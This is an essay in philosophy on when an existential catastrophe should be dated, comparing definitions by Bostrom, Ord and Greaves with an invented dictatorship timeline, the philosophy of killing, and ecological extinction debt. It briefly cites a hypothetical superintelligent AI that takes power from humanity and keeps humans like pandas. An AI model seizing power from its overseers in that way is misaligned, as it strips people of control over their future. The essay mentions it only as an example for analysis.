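# When an Existential Catastrophe Happens: Dating the Loss of Humanity's Long-Term Potential

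## What an existential catastrophe is and why its date is unclear

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of all or nearly all of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the clearest example, but the term also covers outcomes that people would survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. Researchers use the concept to compare dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and to debate how much effort each deserves.

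The usual definitions of an existential catastrophe specify what humanity loses but not when. The catastrophe could be dated to its first cause, the last chance to prevent it, the moment when humanity's prospects collapse, or the final death, and these can be centuries apart.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom called a risk "existential" only if it is both global and terminal, so that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade, would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could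 eventually recover.

This already makes an existential catastrophe hard to date. The same regime would count as one if it lasted forever but not if it fell after ten years, and nobody living in its first year could observe whether it would last.

Bostrom revised the wording in *Existential Risk Reduction as Global Priority* (2013), defining an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) thinks this is probably the most-cited definition and explains why it needs the word "premature". Under the laws of physics, humanity will certainly die out eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe. An extinction at the very end of that span would not take away anything that anyone could have had.

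In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) more briefly defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential catastrophe as that destruction itself. Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Extinction destroys potential, so Ord need not list it separately, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's longer phrase. Neither definition therefore depends on the biological species. If people gradually turned into something else, and their successors flourished, the last *Homo sapiens* could die without any catastrophe.

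An existential risk is the risk that an existential catastrophe occurs, but writers often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives an example from a study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that certain pandemics each had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this would mean that most global pandemics carry no danger of extinction, which is implausible. Presumably they meant that one in ten thousand of these pandemics would end in existential catastrophe.

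The distinction matters for dates because a risk can arise and pass without a catastrophe. Bostrom's example is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists have since established that it could not, but Bostrom still counts the explosion as the first man-made existential risk because the people who had to decide could not rule out ignition. That risk has a fairly exact date even though no catastrophe occurred.

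Ord divides existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent:

- **Extinction** leaves a world without humans.
- **Unrecoverable collapse** leaves humans without civilisation.
- **Unrecoverable dystopia** leaves civilisation intact, but in a terrible form with little or no value.

Because an existential catastrophe must be "unrecoverable", Ord excludes even a new dark age if humanity could recover from it. The EA Forum entry *Existential catastrophe* likewise counts a collapse only if it is both global and irreversible.

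A dystopia need not look like a disaster to the people living in it. In passages quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord considers a world that commits itself forever to a single fundamentalist religion and one that never recognises some serious injustice. Permanently giving up further technological progress could also count. He compares parents who choose not to educate their child, who does not suffer at once, though the choice may have settled much of the child's future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. Looking for mass deaths would not reveal when any of these catastrophes happened.

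Existential catastrophes also vary in speed. Bostrom's 2002 classification includes "bangs", which are relatively sudden extinctions, and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably until almost nothing that people value is left. It is easy to say roughly when a bang occurs, but much less clear what date to give a whimper.

The date can also depend on how much potential humanity must lose before a catastrophe counts as existential. Ord includes destruction that is nearly complete, such as a collapse that leaves minor kinds of flourishing possible or a remote chance of recovery. He writes "I leave the thresholds vague", and requires only that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone, with very little remaining. Convergence Analysis would prefer the definition to mention "the vast majority" of our potential, which is more explicit but still not a figure.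 An asteroid impact that kills everyone qualifies without a figure. But a gradual loss passes a low threshold earlier than a high one, and the gap could be long.

### Potential, expected value and lock-in

Potential is what humanity's future could still amount to. Ord thinks it is very large, because the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions more generations, and settling beyond it could extend our future to trillions of years. He deliberately does not define exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential, and people disagree about whether to measure it by the best future still open or by an average over all of them.

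By some measures, humanity is always losing potential. Galaxies recede beyond its reach every year, and Ord puts the annual loss at about one part in five billion. He does not treat this as a catastrophe or even as a reason to hurry. So the date of an existential catastrophe cannot simply be when potential first falls, because the fall has to be large.

Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that humanity faces only two futures, one worth 100 and one worth nothing. If they are equally likely, the expected value is 50. If the good future has a 90% chance, the expected value is 90. Neither future is worth 90, but the number describes humanity's prospects, which can drop long before anyone is worse off. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes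 the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world.

Lock-in is a state of the world that humanity, once in it, is very unlikely ever to leave, though the term is used a little loosely. Forethought uses it for the *moments* at which certain distributions of power, values or institutions become "effectively permanent". The word "effectively" matters because a state can be very hard to leave but not impossible. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post that grew out of the founding of the organisation Formation Research, uses the term for the *situation* that follows, in which some feature of the world stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer, and describes this definition as a bit vague.

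Some people doubt that anything short of extinction lasts that long. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a common objection to efforts to improve the far future, that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long enough periods, and notes that those who raise it often treat extinction as the exception. If they were right, no dystopia would be unrecoverable, and the only question left would be which stage of an extinction to date the catastrophe from. The definitions above assume that they could be wrong.

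### An invented timeline

The history below is fictional and its numbers are made up, but its main elements come from published sources. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the earth, prevents rebellion through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. They use the story to show that a definition limited to extinction is too narrow, because it would count the eruption as the existential catastrophe rather than the regime. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of around 1% that someone will overthrow it. In another of her cases, the dictatorship is permanent, but only its inner core knows this, and everyone else still hopes it will end.

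| Year | Event | Chances from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Engineers build a new surveillance technology | 10% chance of a world dictatorship |
| 90 | The dictatorship's opponents lose their last means of stopping it | 50% chance of a world dictatorship |
| 100 | The dictatorship takes power | 1% chance that anyone ever overthrows it |
| 150 | The last possibility of overthrow disappears | No chance of overthrow |
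| 200 | The public learns that the regime is permanent | No chance of overthrow |
| 3000 | A supervolcano kills everyone | Humanity is extinct |

A free future is worth 100, while life under the regime and extinction are each worth 0. Setting both at zero keeps the arithmetic simple, but both values are debatable in reality because a dictatorship's subjects might have lives well worth living or lives worse than none, and Greaves points out that it is controversial whether an early extinction would be bad at all.

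The example rests on a few more assumptions. Before year 60 the chance of a world dictatorship is zero. A successful overthrow would restore a free future worth the full 100, which already allows for everything else that might go wrong in a free world, including the eruption. After year 90 the opponents cannot change the odds, although events outside their control may still prevent the takeover.

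The chances are facts about the world, whether or not anyone knows them. In year 150 the public notices nothing, and for the next fifty years people hope for an overthrow that can no longer happen.

These rules determine the expected value at each step. In year 60, for instance, there is a 90% chance of a free future worth 100 and a 10% chance of a dictatorship. The dictatorship is worth 1 in expectation when it takes power, because there is a 1% chance of overthrow. The expected value in year 60 is therefore 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1, down from 100 the year before.

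The existential catastrophe could be dated to any of several years. The events that lead to it begin in year 60, but the odds are then still nine to one against a dictatorship. In year 90 the opponents lose their influence over the outcome, but the odds of a dictatorship are then only even. Most people would probably name year 100 if they heard the story quickly. But recovery remains possible for another 50 years, so on a strict reading of "permanent" the answer might be year 150, when nothing visible happens. The despair comes in year 200, and humanity doesn't die out until year 3000.

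The choice of date affects what a forecast means. Suppose that in year 50 someone estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 75 years. The building of the technology, the opponents' defeat and the takeover all fall inside that window, but the end of all hope, its discovery and the eruption fall outside it. Two forecasters could agree about every line of the table and still publish very different percentages if they date the catastrophe differently. In his own estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, Ord counts a catastrophe with delayed effects, such as climate change, if the point of no return comes within the century, even if the worst of the harm comes later.

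Dating the catastrophe to year 100 can also mislead planners. A foundation that wants to prevent the dictatorship and treats year 100 as its deadline might save its money for a large campaign in year 95, five years after the last means of stopping the takeover has gone. Resisters who think the catastrophe is over in year 100 might disband, even though they still have fifty years to try for the 1% chance of success, which would bring a future worth 100.

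Who is responsible may also depend on the date. If the catastrophe happened in year 60, the focus is on the engineers, who perhaps intended something quite harmless. If it happened in year 90, the focus is on whoever let the opponents lose their last means of resistance, and if in year 100, on the people who seized power. If the date is 150, the blame might fall on an official who closed the final loophole. If it is 3000, the cause is a volcano and no one is to blame.

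## The cause, the commitment and the end of a delayed catastrophe

A catastrophe that unfolds over a long time can be dated in at least three ways. The *first cause* is the event that starts the chain leading to the bad outcome. The *commitment date* is the time from which the outcome is going to happen, though it has not happened yet. The *completion date* is when the outcome is fully realised, for instance when the last human dies.

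In the invented timeline, the cause, the commitment and the end correspond roughly to the building of the surveillance technology in year 60, the takeover in year 100 and the eruption in year 3000. Year 100 is only an approximate date for the commitment because overthrow remains possible until year 150.

### The regime and the volcano

The case for the commitment date comes from Example A, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story of a regime and a supervolcano. In their version, unlike in the timeline, nobody has any chance of escape from the moment the regime takes control. They date the catastrophe to that moment rather than the eruption, because from then on it was "only a matter of time until something or other finished things off".

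Much of the argument depends on the words "something or other". Without the volcano, an asteroid or a plague would eventually have killed everyone, and a few more centuries under the regime would have made little difference. But humanity would have kept a free future without the regime.

This assumes that a free humanity could have survived the eruption, perhaps because it would have stored food or settled other planets by then. If the volcano would have killed everyone anyway, the regime deprived humanity of only a few thousand years of freedom, and the eruption looks much more like the main catastrophe. The timeline avoids this problem because the free future's value of 100 already takes the eruption into account.

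Bostrom's 2013 definition gives the same date as Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument. As they point out, humanity's potential is permanently and drastically reduced from the moment the regime arises, and this does not change during the long period before the volcano erupts.

### When does a killing happen?

Judith Jarvis Thomson set out a smaller version of this problem in "The Time of a Killing" (1971). Suppose that Smith shoots Jones on Monday, and Jones dies of the wound on Friday. When did Smith kill him? Jones is still alive on Wednesday, so it seems that Smith has not killed him yet. But Smith does nothing more to Jones after Monday. In a case from Bennett's "Shooting, Killing, and Dying" (1973), the killer drops dead just as his bullet hits the victim, so it would be clearly wrong to say that he did anything to the victim later.

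Donald Davidson dates the killing to Monday. On his view, to kill someone is to do something that causes their death, and Smith did that on Monday. An awkward consequence is that Jones lives for four days after Smith has killed him. English also has a separate phrase for Jones's condition on Wednesday, "fatally wounded", which suggests that killing involves something more.

Suppose Smith shoots Jones on Monday and Jones dies on Friday. Thomson held that the killing lasts from the shot until the death. But on this view, if Smith himself dies on Tuesday, he is still killing Jones on Wednesday. Thomson also thought that no short answer to exactly when Smith killed Jones is fully satisfactory, and Bennett agrees. "On Monday" suggests that Jones died that day, and "on Friday" suggests that Smith did something that day.

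Another answer draws on the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's analysis of the word "kill". A killing requires both an act and a death, so its date must be a period that includes both, and we can say only that Smith killed Jones that week. This fits ordinary speech fairly well, but it gives odd results when the delay is long. If the bullet stays in Jones's head and kills him ten years later, we would have to say that Smith killed him "during the decade".

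Bennett's own solution is that Smith performed a single action, which was a shooting on Monday and *became* a killing on Friday. The action was over by then, but things can acquire new characteristics after they are gone, as when a man becomes notorious after his death. Richard Wagner's mother gave birth to him in 1813, but this became the birth of the composer of *Parsifal* only around 1880, when he composed it. Bennett also appeals to the law, under which prosecutors may change a charge of assault to homicide if the victim dies, although the accused has done nothing further. Critics reply that Monday's shot was the cause of Jones's death all along, even if nobody could be sure of this until Friday.

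Bennett's account is useful for existential catastrophes because it separates the date of an event from the date when the event comes to fit a description. The dictatorship takes power in year 100, but the loss becomes strictly permanent only in year 150. On Bennett's account, the takeover happened in year 100 but became an existential catastrophe in year 150.

However, the main objection to dating the killing to Monday does not apply to the loss of potential. That objection depends on the meaning of "kill", since nobody has killed a man who is still alive. But a person can lose their potential while still alive. If Jones's wound is certain to be fatal, he loses his prospects of a long life on Monday, even though he is still alive on Wednesday.

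The length of the delay also matters less for a loss of potential than for a killing. Bennett allows that if death is certain and only a minute or two away, it may be literally true that Smith "is killing" Jones as he fires. He thinks certainty without a short delay is not enough to make it true that Smith "has killed" Jones. But certainty does seem to be enough for a loss of potential, and it makes no difference to Example A whether the eruption comes after three years or three thousand.

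The cases also differ in that Jones dies of the gunshot, whereas the regime does not cause the volcano to erupt. A closer parallel to Example A would be a man whom the shot leaves in a permanent coma and who dies years later in a hospital fire. We would readily say that he lost almost everything on the day of the shooting, but we would be unlikely to say that the gunman killed him.

### Extinction debt

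Ecologists often study populations that are heading for extinction but still look healthy. *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (Tilman, May, Lehman and colleagues, 1994) predicts that even moderate habitat destruction will doom the dominant species in the patches that remain. The paper calls these extinctions a "debt" because they happen generations after the destruction that causes them. "Extinction debt" usually refers to the number of species that are doomed but not yet extinct.

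In its simplest form, for one species, the model behind this prediction is a single equation:

dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − mp

Here the landscape consists of many small sites. The species occupies a share p of them, and people have destroyed a share D. The species colonises new sites at rate c and dies on occupied sites at rate m. Colonists spread from occupied sites but succeed only on intact, empty sites, which make up a share 1 − D − p of the total.

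The population stops changing when colonisation and death balance, at p = 1 − D − m/c. It can therefore survive only if D is less than 1 − m/c. If c is 0.25 and m is 0.1, this limit is 0.6. In an undamaged landscape, the species then occupies 60% of all sites and seems secure. If people destroy 65% of the sites, it declines towards zero.

But the decline can be very slow. If we measure time in years, the species in this example shrinks by about 1.25% a year once it is rare, and takes about 55 years to halve. Its commitment date would be the year of the destruction, and its completion date could be centuries later.

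The full model ranks many species by how well they compete for a site. A better competitor immediately displaces a worse one, but worse competitors survive because they spread faster and reach empty sites first. The best competitors spread slowly, so they die out first when habitat disappears, since a low c means a low limit on D. Without competitors, a weed with the same death rate that colonised four times as fast could survive until people had destroyed 90% of the habitat.

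According to *Doomed to extinction* (1994), a Down To Earth magazine report on the research, Tilman estimated that destroying half of the Earth's habitat would eliminate only about 10% of species. But once 60% to 80% of habitat was destroyed, losses would rise sharply with even a very slight increase in destruction. He also warned that some species that seem to be doing well may already be doomed to extinction within the next hundred years or so, even if people preserve all their remaining habitat.

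These commitment dates are only as reliable as the model, and the ecologist Craig Loehle, in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited*, argues that Tilman and his colleagues applied it too widely. They assumed that destroyed sites are scattered finely across the landscape, so that every population loses some of its offspring to them. Loehle imagines a grid of 100 by 100 sites with one solid block of 30 by 30 destroyed. The block covers 9% of the land, but only the sites along its edge lose offspring to it, so the effect on reproduction is equivalent to a D of 0.66%. He concludes that the model overestimates extinctions where large patches of habitat survive. For damage that repeatedly kills organisms at random, such as slash-and-burn farming, he thinks the true debt is even worse than the model predicts. Two ecologists could therefore disagree about whether the species in the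 same forest are committed to extinction.

Even when the model is right, a species is doomed only if its habitat stays as it is. Meyer (2018), in *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration*, studied how long people have to repair the damage. She added the "Allee effect" to the equation. This is the tendency of some organisms to reproduce or spread less successfully when they are rare. With the same values of c and m as above, and a moderately strong Allee effect, the species starts to die out once it has lost 20% of its habitat, rather than 60%.

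In Meyer's main example, people destroy 25% of the habitat at time 0 and later restore some of it, leaving 10% destroyed. If they do this at time 100, the population recovers. By time 140, the population is so small that it will die out even in the better habitat. The deadline for restoration is time 122. Meyer also cites Hanski's model of Finnish forest species, in which immediate restoration saved species that would have been lost after a 30-year delay.

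The commitment date in Meyer's example depends on the prospects for restoring the habitat. If nobody is ever going to restore it, the species is on its way to extinction from time 0. But if restoration is a real possibility, it seems wrong to call the species committed before time 122. "Going to happen" has to mean something like "going to happen in nearly all the ways that events could realistically go from here". If it meant only that the outcome does in fact follow, every extinction would have been committed since the beginning of the world.

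Some ecologists use a much weaker standard. For the maps in *Time‐lagged effects of habitat fragmentation on terrestrial mammals in Madagascar*, researchers counted a population as "committed to extirpation", or local extinction, if it had more than a 5% chance of dying out. That standard may be sensible for finding places that need protection, but under it, humanity in the timeline would be committed to the dictatorship in year 60, when it still has a 90% chance of staying free.

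### Dating the catastrophe too early

It is also unclear why anyone who traces the catastrophe back to year 60 should stop there. The table starts in year 60, but that year's events had earlier causes. The engineers had teachers and parents, and their technology depended on earlier inventions.

One definition that Greaves considers, Candidate Definition 3.1, would allow the date to slide back in this way. It defines an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures this value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The definition is *ex post*, so it depends on how things actually turn out and not on how likely that outcome was. For example, a takeover that seemed permanent would not count if the regime soon collapsed.

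The difficulty lies in the words "brings about". Suppose you help someone cross the road. This slightly changes the timing of that person's day, then of other people's days, and eventually which children are born. A century later, as a result, a permanent totalitarian regime takes over the world. Your help brought about the loss of most of the value of humanity's future, so by Definition 3.1 your help seems to have been an existential catastrophe.

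Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but does not think it refutes the definition. Nobody would have a reason to stop people from helping others across roads, because nobody can foresee such effects, and refusing to help is just as likely to lead to a tyranny. The definition may therefore be harmless as a way of defining a category of events, but it is much less useful for finding a date, because thousands of ordinary events over many centuries would all qualify. Bennett's account of killing does not solve this problem either, since the help could be an innocent act that later *became* the destruction of humanity's future.

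We could exclude the road crossing by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself. Greaves calls this the "intrinsicality requirement", and it works fairly well for ordinary disasters. The Boxing Day Tsunami was a catastrophe, and not just the cause of one, partly because we naturally include the deaths when we talk about the tsunami. Helping someone across the road contains no such harm, so it could cause an existential catastrophe without being one.

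Greaves rejects the requirement because it would also exclude the standard examples. Most of what humanity loses in an existential catastrophe is spread over its whole future, or the future it would have had if it had survived. This loss is not part of the takeover or the collapse on any natural view of where those events end. She has some doubts about the requirement even for ordinary disasters. The harm that COVID-19 did to education and the economy over several years arguably counts towards how great a catastrophe it was, although much of this harm came after the pandemic.

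The intrinsicality requirement would push the catastrophe's date towards the end of the timeline. The takeover in year 100 might be a quiet coup in which nobody dies, while the eruption in year 3000 kills everyone. We would again date the catastrophe to the eruption, which is the result Example A was meant to rule out.

Greaves suggests a better repair, which is to keep the long-term effects but define "brings about" more strictly. The chain of events leading to the loss might have to be predictable, or robust enough that small changes at the start would not break it. The road crossing clearly would not count, because the regime might never have existed if you had reached the kerb two seconds later.

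The surveillance technology is a harder case. A thoughtful engineer in year 60 could have foreseen the danger, so the route to dictatorship was predictable in one sense. But it was not robust, since nine out of ten histories that begin with this technology end without a dictatorship. The route from the takeover in year 100 is much more robust, because the regime becomes permanent in 99 cases out of 100.

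The eruption is certain to end humanity, but it fails to meet Definition 3.1 for a different reason. The timeline gives life under the regime a value of 0, so the eruption destroys no value. If life under the regime were worth even 2, the eruption would destroy all the remaining value of humanity's future, and Definition 3.1 would count it as an existential catastrophe as well, 2,900 years after the takeover.

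The repaired definition favours year 100 over year 60. But it does not specify how robust the chain has to be, so a chance of 50% is much harder to judge than one of 10% or 99%. It is also hardly an ex post definition any more, because it depends on what was likely as well as what happened. Greaves thinks it may then be more natural to define an existential catastrophe directly by the loss of expected value.

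## Measuring the loss by potential or by expected value

The best-known definitions of an existential catastrophe refer to humanity's potential, not to expected value. Whether this affects the date of the catastrophe depends on what "potential" means. Greaves considers three possible meanings: the value of the best future humanity can still reach, the expected value of the future, and the expected value the future would have if humanity acted as well as possible from now on.

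The table shows the best possible future and the expected value over the invented timeline. After year 90, for example, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5.

| Year | Event | Best future still possible | Expected value | Fall in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 60 | | 100 | 100 | |
| 60 | New surveillance technology | 100 | 90.1 | 10% |
| 90 | Opponents lose their last means of resistance | 100 | 50.5 | 44% |
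| 100 | Takeover | 100 | 1 | 98% |
| 150 | Last possibility of overthrow disappears | 0 | 0 | All of the remainder |

### The best future still possible

If potential is the value of the best possible future, it can shrink but never grow, because an impossible future cannot become possible. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party where they would have met their soulmate, and so may lose any chance of a lifelong relationship with that person. An existential catastrophe would be a drastic loss of the same kind for humanity.

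On this reading, the catastrophe in the timeline happens in year 150, because until then someone might still overthrow the regime and bring about a future worth 100. The reading is attractive because it uses "permanent" in its literal sense.

But Greaves doubts that any future ever becomes strictly impossible. Even if humanity died out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore everyone. The chance of this is extremely small but not zero. The best possible future would therefore still be worth 100 after year 150, and even after the eruption in year 3000, so the catastrophe would have no date.

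One could reply that we should count only realistic possibilities, but we would then have to say how probable a future must be to count as realistic. If the minimum is 0.1%, the date is still year 150. If it is 2%, the date moves to year 100, when the chance of a free future drops to 1%. The date would therefore depend on probabilities, and Greaves thinks the natural way to take account of them is to use expected value.

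She also objects that this reading gives the wrong result for a dictatorship that might be overthrown. A 1% chance of overthrow is better than none, but it hardly seems enough to stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe. But if we look only at the best possible future, a world with a 1% chance of freedom has as much potential as one with a 99% chance.

### Expected value and the loss threshold

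Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrived at expected value through a similar case. In their Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition leaves unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe, and both answers are awkward. If it isn't, the term excludes the kind of event we want to prevent. If it is and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. They conclude that "potential isn't binary" and that the takeover greatly reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it.

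Under their own proposal, Definition (iii), an existential catastrophe is therefore any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves's Candidate Definition 4.1 is almost the same, but specifies the expected value "of the future of humanity". Without those words, human extinction might not qualify if distant aliens, whom we will never meet, enjoy lives of enormous total value, because it might then remove only a tiny fraction of all the value in the universe. Michael Aird, who wrote the Convergence Analysis post on definitions, raises a similar worry about potential in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*

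In formal versions of her definition, Greaves calls the fraction α. An event is an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinct)]

E(before) and E(after) are the expected values without and with the event, and E(extinct) is the expected value if humanity immediately but painlessly died out. The left side is the loss the event causes, and the expression in square brackets is everything humanity has to lose. The exact meanings of "before" and "after" depend on which probabilities we use. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She does not mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

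Extinction is worth 0 in the timeline, which makes the calculation simple. With α at 50% or 90%, there are two existential catastrophes, in years 100 and 150. If α were 40%, the opponents' defeat in year 90 would be a third. If α were 99%, the takeover in year 100 would narrowly fail to qualify, so the only existential catastrophe would be in year 150.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that there can be two catastrophes. If humanity enters the regime and later loses its hope of escape, it first loses most of its expected value and then most of what remained. Each loss is large compared with what humanity had just before it. The second is large even though the resisters in year 149 have only a 1% chance of freedom, because that chance is all they have left.

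But this way of counting is a poor guide to the size of each loss. The opponents' defeat in year 90 costs 39.6 points of expected value and does not count as a catastrophe if α is 50%, whereas the end of all hope in year 150 costs 1 point and does count. We could avoid this by comparing every loss with the original 100, but then even the extinction of a humanity whose prospects were already poor would not be an existential catastrophe, which seems worse.

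The catastrophe in year 150 also depends on the assumption that life under the regime is worth nothing. If it is worth 2 instead, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, and it drops to 2 in year 150. That 33% fall doesn't meet a 50% threshold. The takeover still removes 94% of the expected value, so year 100 is a much more robust date than year 150.

The exact threshold can matter even when every future is either very good or very bad, because an event can change the chances of a good future without settling them. The futures in the timeline are all worth either 100 or 0, for example, but whether year 90 counts still depends on the threshold. Some philosophers hope that the threshold will rarely matter, and Forethought quotes Bostrom's view that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad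 ones.

Forethought also argues that many futures lie between the two extremes. In one example, governments can eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but this would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the best future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. No reasonable α would make forming it an existential catastrophe, although it lowers expected value by more than the extinction risk did. Convergence Analysis calls permanent losses below the threshold "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

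### Potential that humanity keeps but never uses

Ord also mentions measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves thinks this would exclude many of the cases we most want to include. A permanent dictatorship, for example, is frightening because we do not expect people to act well under it.

In the timeline, potential is still about 100 in year 99, because "humanity" includes the people planning the takeover, who would call it off if they followed the best course of action. If the rulers could in principle give up power voluntarily, potential would remain high even after year 150, though they are never going to do so. We could instead measure what the regime's opponents would achieve by acting as well as they can. That quantity falls in year 90, but it measures the power of one group, and other groups lose their power at other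 times.

One advantage of this reading is that it preserves Aird's distinction between losing potential and keeping it but never using it well, which expected value tends to blur. A pianist who loses her hands and one who gives up practising may be equally unlikely ever to play a great concert. Their expected achievements would then be the same, but we would say that only the first has lost her potential.

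Dickens (2020), in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, describes a future in which humanity resembles the second pianist. The population settles at about 10 billion, poverty disappears, and people become somewhat happier. But they never live on other planets, and they do nothing about the suffering of wild animals. After a few billion years, the sun expands and everyone dies. Dickens thinks that, compared with what humanity could have achieved, this future would be nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe, but that it "doesn't happen at any particular time", because it is the absence of an event.

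If potential is what humanity could achieve by acting well, it remains high in this story until it is too late to leave the Earth. Expected value depends instead on what people were likely to do. If they were always going to stay at home, the expected value was low from the beginning and never fell much. But if they were once likely to settle other planets, it fell when they lost interest. A change of mind could in theory be as catastrophic as an asteroid, but it would have to be very durable, because expected value already includes the chance that a later generation will change its mind again.

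I doubt everyone would accept that a loss of interest is a catastrophe, and usage is inconsistent. The EA Forum entry defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys potential, but then says that potential "can fail to be fully realized" even if humans survive indefinitely. Dickens roughly estimates a 50% chance of a "fast" existential catastrophe and a 2% chance that civilisation achieves its potential. Counting every failure to use our potential as an existential catastrophe would therefore raise his first estimate to about 98%.

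### Escape and recovery

Suppose that, against the odds, rebels overthrow the regime in year 130. The expected value jumps from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. "Eucatastrophe" was J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They think the Earth has probably already had at least one, the origin of life, which may have made the planet's future far more valuable in expectation.

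Greaves requires the gain to be comparable to the existing expected value, or greater. By this standard, even a failed coup in year 100 might be a eucatastrophe, because if the danger then passes for good, the expected value almost doubles, from 50.5 to 100. She shows more generally that when a very good and a much worse outcome are both reasonably likely, settling the matter tends to produce a eucatastrophe or a catastrophe, depending on which outcome it favors. But if the good outcome is already almost certain, its arrival adds little expected value. Had the danger from the surveillance technology passed for good soon after year 60, the expected value would have risen by only 11%.

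On an ex post definition, the rebels' success in year 130 shows that it was a mistake to date the catastrophe to year 100, because the takeover deprived humanity of only thirty years of freedom. Someone who used such a definition in year 110 could say only that there was a 99% probability that an existential catastrophe had happened.

On the expected-value definition, humanity still suffered an existential catastrophe in year 100, and then enjoyed a eucatastrophe in year 130. Similarly, if a patient with a 1% chance of survival recovers, we don't conclude that her prospects were good all along. Greaves adds that this description explains why, given the evidence at the time, avoiding the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, even though its effects turned out to be much less bad than expected.

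The drawback is that the words "existential catastrophe" begin to sound exaggerated. A historian in year 500, living in a flourishing free society, would say that the takeover had *nearly* destroyed humanity's potential. I think she would be using the word "destroyed" correctly, but her usage is of little use to anyone in year 100, who cannot wait four centuries to find out what happened.

### Whether the loss must be permanent

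Unlike Bostrom's definition, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's does not mention permanence. To show why a definition might need to, Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century, more than the total expected to live after 2200. All of them live in unrelieved torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

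If enough people suffer, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, so it counts as an existential catastrophe under Definition 4.1, even though humanity's prospects in 2200 are as good as ever. Greaves admits that the case is unrealistic. She would still consider excluding it, because the dangers that actually worry people would lower the value of humanity's entire future, and her preferred definition requires a "permanent loss".

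"Permanent" is ambiguous here. If we always measure value from the 2020s onwards, the sadist's damage is permanent, because nothing that happens later can undo it. Greaves points out that we could instead ask, at every later time, how much value still lies ahead. On this test, the damage is over by 2200 and the case does not count.

The second test excludes the sadist, but it could also bring back the problem with Example B. After the overthrow in year 130, the future ahead is worth 100 again. If permanence depends on what actually happens, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, and we again have to wait to see how things turn out before we can say whether one has occurred.

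A better solution is to apply the test to expectations, which keeps year 100 as a date and excludes the sadist's case. In year 100, people can expect the future to be almost worthless then and at every later time, because there is a 99% chance that the regime will last. The loss is permanent in expectation, even if an unlikely rebellion later reverses it. In the sadist's case, by contrast, everyone could predict the return to normal. Applying the test to expectations also fits Greaves's description of the standard cases as ones in which *expected* welfare is depressed across the whole future.

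Forethought describes how a loss could become permanent in stages. A dictator might at first be able to keep power for only ten years, use that time to find a way to stay for another twenty, and then use artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to stay forever. Under a strict condition of permanence, the first seizure of power would not count. But if the later steps were likely from the start, most of the expected value was lost at the first step, and that loss was already likely to be permanent.

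### Disagreement about values

All these calculations assume that we know what each future is worth. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that definitions of existential risk in terms of potential or expected value reflect the values of a small group. They call this group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It holds that humans should explore "posthuman" forms of life and that we should maximise total well-being, and it strongly emphasises the far future. Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous to rely on an unpopular view when so much is uncertain, though they do not claim that such a view must be false.

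They point out that Bostrom's classification treats failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A humanity that lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for the next billion years, without major technological progress, would therefore belong in the same category as one that soon died in a nuclear war. Many people would find this hard to believe.

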